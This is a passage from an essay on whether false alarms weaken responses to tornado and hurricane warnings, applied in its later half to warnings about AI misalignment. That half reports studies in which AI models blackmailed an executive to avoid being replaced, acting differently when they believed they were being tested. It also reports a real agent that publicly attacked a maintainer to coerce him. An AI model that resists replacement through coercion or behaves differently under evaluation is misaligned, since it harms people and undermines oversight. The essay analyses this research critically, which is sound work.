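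Residents can also look at the sky, turn on the television or phone a neighbour, whereas students in Bliss's experiment had only the alarm. Ugarov cites a survey of the area struck by the 1999 Oklahoma City tornado, where 55% of residents had received the warning from more than one source and almost 90% eventually sheltered or left. Another survey, after the 2011 Alabama tornadoes, found that most people had followed the media and begun sheltering only when a tornado was a minute or two away. More notice seems to encourage people to wait. When Ugarov's online respondents imagined having 40 minutes' notice, the share who would shelter at home fell from 54% to 32%, while the share who would drive out of the tornado's path rose from 7% to 17%.

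Checking a warning before acting probably protects people from the worst of the cry-wolf effect, because confirming that there is a tornado can overcome their doubts about the siren. False alarms may also cause some of this checking. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 55% of participants said that a false alarm would make them look for more information before acting next time. But if false alarms had no other effect on checking, people in counties with more of them should check more, and Trainor found that they checked less.

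Other people's behaviour can make a household more or less likely to evacuate. Roulston and Smith observe that a household may decide whether to leave by watching its neighbours, so decisions within a community aren't independent. A sceptical family may leave because its more cautious neighbours do, which would hide its scepticism from researchers. If everyone on the street is sceptical, each family that stays encourages others to stay. Huang and colleagues found that people are more likely to leave when they see others leaving, which is consistent with this but doesn't show which case is more common.

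The time between false alarms is a weaker explanation for the difference between the laboratory and field results. Laboratory sessions pack many alarms together, while residents' memories can fade between warnings. But South Carolinians still evacuated for Hurricane Fran within two months of Bertha's false alarm, and Demuth and colleagues found little complacency in southern Georgia despite more than 25 tornado warnings in one day. The casualty evidence doesn't help much in testing this explanation, because Simmons and Sutter found a false-alarm effect whether they used one year of warnings or two.

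Finally, people may trust a forecaster for reasons other than accuracy. This fits the lack of anger after false alarms in the southeastern surveys. It also fits the evacuations for Irma, when neighbours who had seen the same hurricanes miss left at different rates depending on their politics. It is less clear that trust keeps people sheltering from tornadoes, because trust and sheltering had almost no correlation in Trainor's survey.

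Of these explanations, access to other evidence has the best support, because it also accounts for the large difference in response between a county as a whole and a tornado's path. Poor feedback probably also contributes for tornadoes.

### Telling a small effect from none

The field results make strict matching very unlikely, but they don't show whether the effect is small or absent. The laboratory results don't establish how small it might be, either. The 2% estimate from Hembach-Stunden's experiment assumes that response falls linearly as the false-alarm ratio rises, even at higher ratios than the groups experienced. But when the ratio rises from 75% to 85%, the share of warnings that prove true drops from 25% to 15%, a fall of two-fifths. If people respond to that proportional change, the same experiment implies a reduction in response of about 7%. The southeastern surveys are hard to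 reconcile with a 7% reduction but could easily have missed a 2% reduction.

To detect the smaller effect, researchers would have to distinguish a response of 60% from one of 58.6%. For an 80% chance of doing so, the number of people needed in each of two groups of counties is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.586 × 0.414) / 0.014² ≈ 19,000

That assumes people respond independently. If people who faced the same storm respond as similarly as the Oklahoma City figures suggest, researchers who interview 20 people after each warning need nearly four times as many people. That means about 3,500 warnings per group, more than the country had in 2025. Comparing counties 30 points apart instead of ten would reduce that number to roughly 400 warnings per group, still far more than Trainor's 17 events.

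Finding no significant difference in a study that size wouldn't prove that the effect is zero. To show that the effect is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. They could start from Ugarov's estimate that tornado warnings save about 19 lives a year, not counting people outdoors or at work. A 2% fall in response would then mean less than half an additional death a year, and a fall as large as the one in Trainor's any-action result would mean about one and a half.

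Following the same residents for several years would be more efficient, because researchers could compare each person's responses to successive warnings. They would need to know whether each person was inside the warned area, what had happened after every earlier warning they received, what they could see or hear of the current storm, and how many minutes they took to shelter. Phone location data can show that a family has left the coast, but can't reliably show that it has moved from the living room to the hallway, so for tornadoes researchers would still have to ask people what they did within a few days of each warning.

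## What the findings can say about warnings of AI misalignment

Critics now accuse AI researchers and companies of crying wolf too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) replied that the industry had raised such alarms for years, that none had come true and that the public no longer knew what to believe. *The Boy Who Cried AI* (Hendershott, 2026) warned that people whose leaders constantly lie to them lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood.

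Others think society should expect and tolerate false alarms. An essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that people usually warn about bad events while they are still unlikely, so most warnings should come to nothing even when the person giving them is right. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a cry, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. This is the cost rule from the road-salting experiment, with a threshold of 1%.

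The essay also notes that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now say "crying wolf" about any alarm that proves unnecessary. Hendershott writes about lies and Jones mainly about hype. The difference matters because a liar's warning is no evidence of a wolf, but an honest warning that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on.

Much of the dispute concerns misalignment demonstrations, published tests in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, usually in situations the researchers set up. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call their demonstrations early warning signs. They want developers to measure and fix such failures before giving more authority to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as sending emails or editing files.

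### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) describes tests of 16 AI models from several companies. In the main experiment, a model managed email for a fictional firm and had a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction. It could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop him. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached.

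Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. The table shows how Opus 4's rate changed with the conditions.

| Condition | Blackmail rate, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | 96% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither | 0% |
| Both, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |

In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. Even if it blackmailed every time it gave no verdict, the overall rate was at most about 30%:

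0.214 × 0.551 + 0.648 × 0.065 + 0.138 × 1 ≈ 0.30

A few extra lines in the prompt cut the rate by more than half. This makes the 96% a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, and Anthropic did not present it as one. The company wrote that it had seen no such behaviour in real use, that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, and that it wanted to warn early of future harm.

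Willison recalls in *Agentic Misalignment* that the blackmail had already attracted a lot of media attention when Anthropic first mentioned it at the launch of Claude 4. Fortune (2025) reported the 96% rate, along with Anthropic's comment that a more extreme test, in which models could let the executive die, was "extremely contrived". Some later retellings were less accurate. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that every model burrowed into systems it had no authority to enter. But the researchers had given the models full access to the firm's email, and one model, Llama 4 Maverick, never blackmailed anyone with the original prompt.

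The harshest criticism in the same article comes from David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science and technology advisers, who called the study irresponsible. He said that the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that blackmail was the only logical result, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

Sacks is right that the prompts were reworked. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude, in a post quoted on the forum page *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. But Lynch was shocked that the prompts also worked on other companies' models, for which nobody had tuned them. Blackmail was also not the only logical result, since GPT-4o did it in 15% of runs and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%. Sacks also said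 that the model was only following a form of instruction, which is hard to reconcile with the 37% blackmail rate after an instruction not to blackmail.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a more careful objection. It distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. A scenario that closes off every harmless option can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often the model would blackmail someone in a less contrived setting. The paper also questions language that attributes intentions to models. Anthropic's announcement used such language when it put the blackmail down to "deliberate strategic reasoning" (quoted in Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*).

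Summerfield and colleagues want stronger evidence because they think the risk of AI misalignment deserves to be taken seriously. They also note that the press often reports misalignment research in lurid terms.

### How later events change the verdict

By summer 2026 there was a real case somewhat like the blackmail study. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software library's maintainer after he rejected its code, to pressure him into reversing the decision. The case gave anyone who had dismissed the study as staged a reason to reconsider, because the agent had tried to coerce a real person.

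But the quarrel was over rejected code, not a shutdown, and the agent published its attack instead of threatening to reveal a secret. The incident supports Anthropic's warning if the warning was that agents might act against people who obstruct them, but not if it was that AI systems will blackmail people to survive.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on the problem, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why*. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted no blackmail in any scenario of the company's evaluation. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Opus 4 had behaved much better when it stated that it was in a test.

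If AI blackmail never becomes a problem in real use, sceptics could say the warning was false, and Anthropic could say it worked. Tornado researchers don't have this difficulty, because a warning has no effect on the tornado.

### Why nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio

A tornado warning applies to a specific place until a set time, and officials later judge whether it was correct. Researchers who publish a demonstration of AI misalignment usually claim only that something can happen, without saying where or by when, so no number of years without it happening can refute the claim.

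To calculate a false alarm ratio (FAR), someone would also have to decide what counts as one warning. Anthropic mentioned the blackmail at a product launch and then published a full study, and journalists and television guests repeated the story for months. That could count as one warning or several dozen. Atkins's version was also stronger than Anthropic's, so hers could prove false even if Anthropic's was true.

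Suppose researchers publish ten demonstrations of misaligned AI behaviour, and three years later someone judges whether each was a false warning, using two standards. Under the harm standard, a warning is false unless the behaviour has since harmed someone in real use. Under the error standard, it is false only if later work has shown that the original result was wrong.

| What happened within three years | Warnings | Harm standard | Error standard |
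|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour harmed someone in real use | 1 | True | Not false |
| Something similar happened, without harm | 2 | False | Not false |
| Developers fixed the behaviour first | 3 | False | Not false |
| Nothing yet | 2 | False | Not false |
| Other researchers found a mistake in the test | 2 | False | False |

Harm standard: FAR = 9 / 10 = 90%

Error standard: FAR = 2 / 10 = 20%

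From the same facts, a critic could quote a false-alarm ratio of 90% under the harm standard and a defender could quote 20% under the error standard. The harm standard counts three successful repairs as false alarms, which seems perverse if the point of warning was to get the behaviour fixed. The error standard is too generous, because it counts a result in the researchers' favour if it holds up in the laboratory, even if it never matters to anyone. The three-year limit is also arbitrary. If one of the two behaviours in the "nothing yet" row harms someone in the fourth year, the ratio under the harm standard falls to 80%.

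Hubinger's warning does have a deadline and a probability, but the false alarm ratio is still a poor measure of it. If ten people each warned of an independent danger with a 10% chance of happening, there would be about a 35% chance that none of the ten happened (0.9^10). The false alarm ratio would then be 100%, even though every warning had stated the chance correctly. For extinction warnings, any ratio that people calculate must be 100%, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true.

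The worldspiritsockpuppet essay proposes collecting the predictions of a person or movement and scoring them quantitatively. This would be fairer to someone who sincerely gives a 10% chance, but it can't work for most demonstrations, because they don't include a probability or a deadline.

### What carries over from the field studies

In the southeastern tornado surveys, residents' estimates of how often warnings were false had almost no correlation with their counties' official records. AI warnings have no official record, so people can go only by their impressions. Jones's article lists warnings about AI alongside Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear, Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for the metaverse and Elon Musk's timetable for reaching Mars. A reader who counts all of these as false alarms could lose patience with AI safety researchers because of forecasts that other people made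 about other technologies.

The track record of AI warnings, good or bad, is therefore not enough to infer whether the public trusts them. Accuracy still matters, because specialists such as Summerfield and colleagues check the methods, and officials may listen to them.

In Trainor's telephone survey, people who trusted local forecasters rated false alarms as less frequent. Trust may lower people's estimates of false alarms, and perceiving fewer false alarms may also raise trust. AI companies have a problem with trust that the Weather Service doesn't, because they sell the product they warn about. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said that talk of a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI sounded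 like "pre-IPO marketing", since both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Scott Alexander answers this suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also argues that the heads of the companies held these fears before they had companies. These points answer the charge of bad faith well, but they don't establish how often the warnings prove false, and they may not persuade distrustful people. If a poll found that sceptics remember many false AI alarms, researchers couldn't conclude that the alarms caused the scepticism, because the scepticism may have come first.

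Some tornado researchers think that residents may forgive a warning that nearly came true. Similarly, people may not hold it against AI researchers if a warning is followed by a minor incident instead of a disaster. But close calls can also reassure people. Frank, the Georgia man who stayed in his recliner, had concluded from earlier storms that tornadoes went around him. Lynch and colleagues call the coding agent's attack on the maintainer a real-world warning sign. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) is calmer. It attributes the year's incidents with rogue AI agents more to poor oversight and engineering flaws than to mysterious new abilities, and argues that known security practices can reduce the danger. The hazard studies give no way to predict which view most people will adopt.

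The hurricane evidence may be the closest parallel to what happened in September 2026. Prospect notes that Coxon's claims were not new but had far more impact than similar earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) contrasts the strong reaction to him with the weak reactions when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and when two senior researchers left OpenAI in 2024. It attributes the difference largely to the public mood, including opposition to data centres, which was almost absent in those years.

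Years of warnings without a catastrophe had evidently not stopped the public from responding to another warning. Similarly, more South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Fran than for Bertha, which had just missed them. But Fran was the stronger storm, and by 2026 AI was more capable and less popular than in 2023. The reaction to Coxon might have been even stronger without the earlier warnings, but nobody can test this.

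Opinion polls alone could miss a cry-wolf effect in AI warnings. Surveys may have missed one for tornadoes, since there are signs in casualty records of an effect that the southeastern surveys didn't find. People may tell a pollster that they take AI risk seriously while a company quietly shortens its safety tests or a legislator drops a bill. Casualty researchers could compare thousands of tornadoes, but serious AI incidents are still few, and there is no set of otherwise similar places that have received different numbers of AI warnings.

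### Limits of the analogy

Tornado and hurricane researchers studied how households decide to protect themselves, whereas most warnings about misalignment are for companies and governments to act on. A company's engineers can check a warning by rerunning the test, much as a resident can look at the sky, and Anthropic published its code so that others could do this. In the blackmail case, the company that issued the warning also retrained the model, while residents in the weather studies neither issued the warnings nor had any control over the storms.

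Journalists also differ from households in that they decide whether other people hear a warning. Jones and Prospect both complain that reporters have been too credulous. If editors instead grew tired of the subject, they might not cover the next demonstration, and a survey of public attitudes to AI warnings would not detect the missing coverage.

Acting on a warning about AI misalignment is also a much greater sacrifice than spending ten minutes in a shelter. A company that delays a product bears much of the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. The company could believe the warning as firmly as the public does and still have good commercial reasons to ignore it, so its inaction wouldn't be evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

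Precautions that require little sacrifice are easier to justify. The Korea Times rejects panic over extinction but still calls for companies to disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially and for Congress to fund the testing of high-risk models. People can doubt the worst warnings and still support such measures, just as some South Carolinians may have doubted the governor and evacuated anyway.

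As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether false warnings about AI weaken the response to later ones, though the literature is growing so fast that one could easily have been missed. Work on AI policy has begun to cite hazard research. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), for example, refers to a study by Sawada, Kanai and Kotani of cry-wolf effects in flood warnings.

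The nearest measurement is of whether warnings about AI persuade people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book on AI extinction. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The respondents had all chosen to attend. They also gave their second answers immediately after the event, so the study can't show what they would think after several years without a disaster.

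Researchers could adapt the seasonal-forecast experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues. They would give randomly chosen groups different histories of AI warnings, some followed by real incidents and others by nothing, and then show everyone the same new demonstration. Asking how much each person would pay for a precaution, or how strict a safety rule they would support, could reveal even a slightly weaker response. To learn about officials, researchers would have to follow the same legislative staff through several real warnings. Like the hurricane researchers, they would have only a few events to study, each different from the last.
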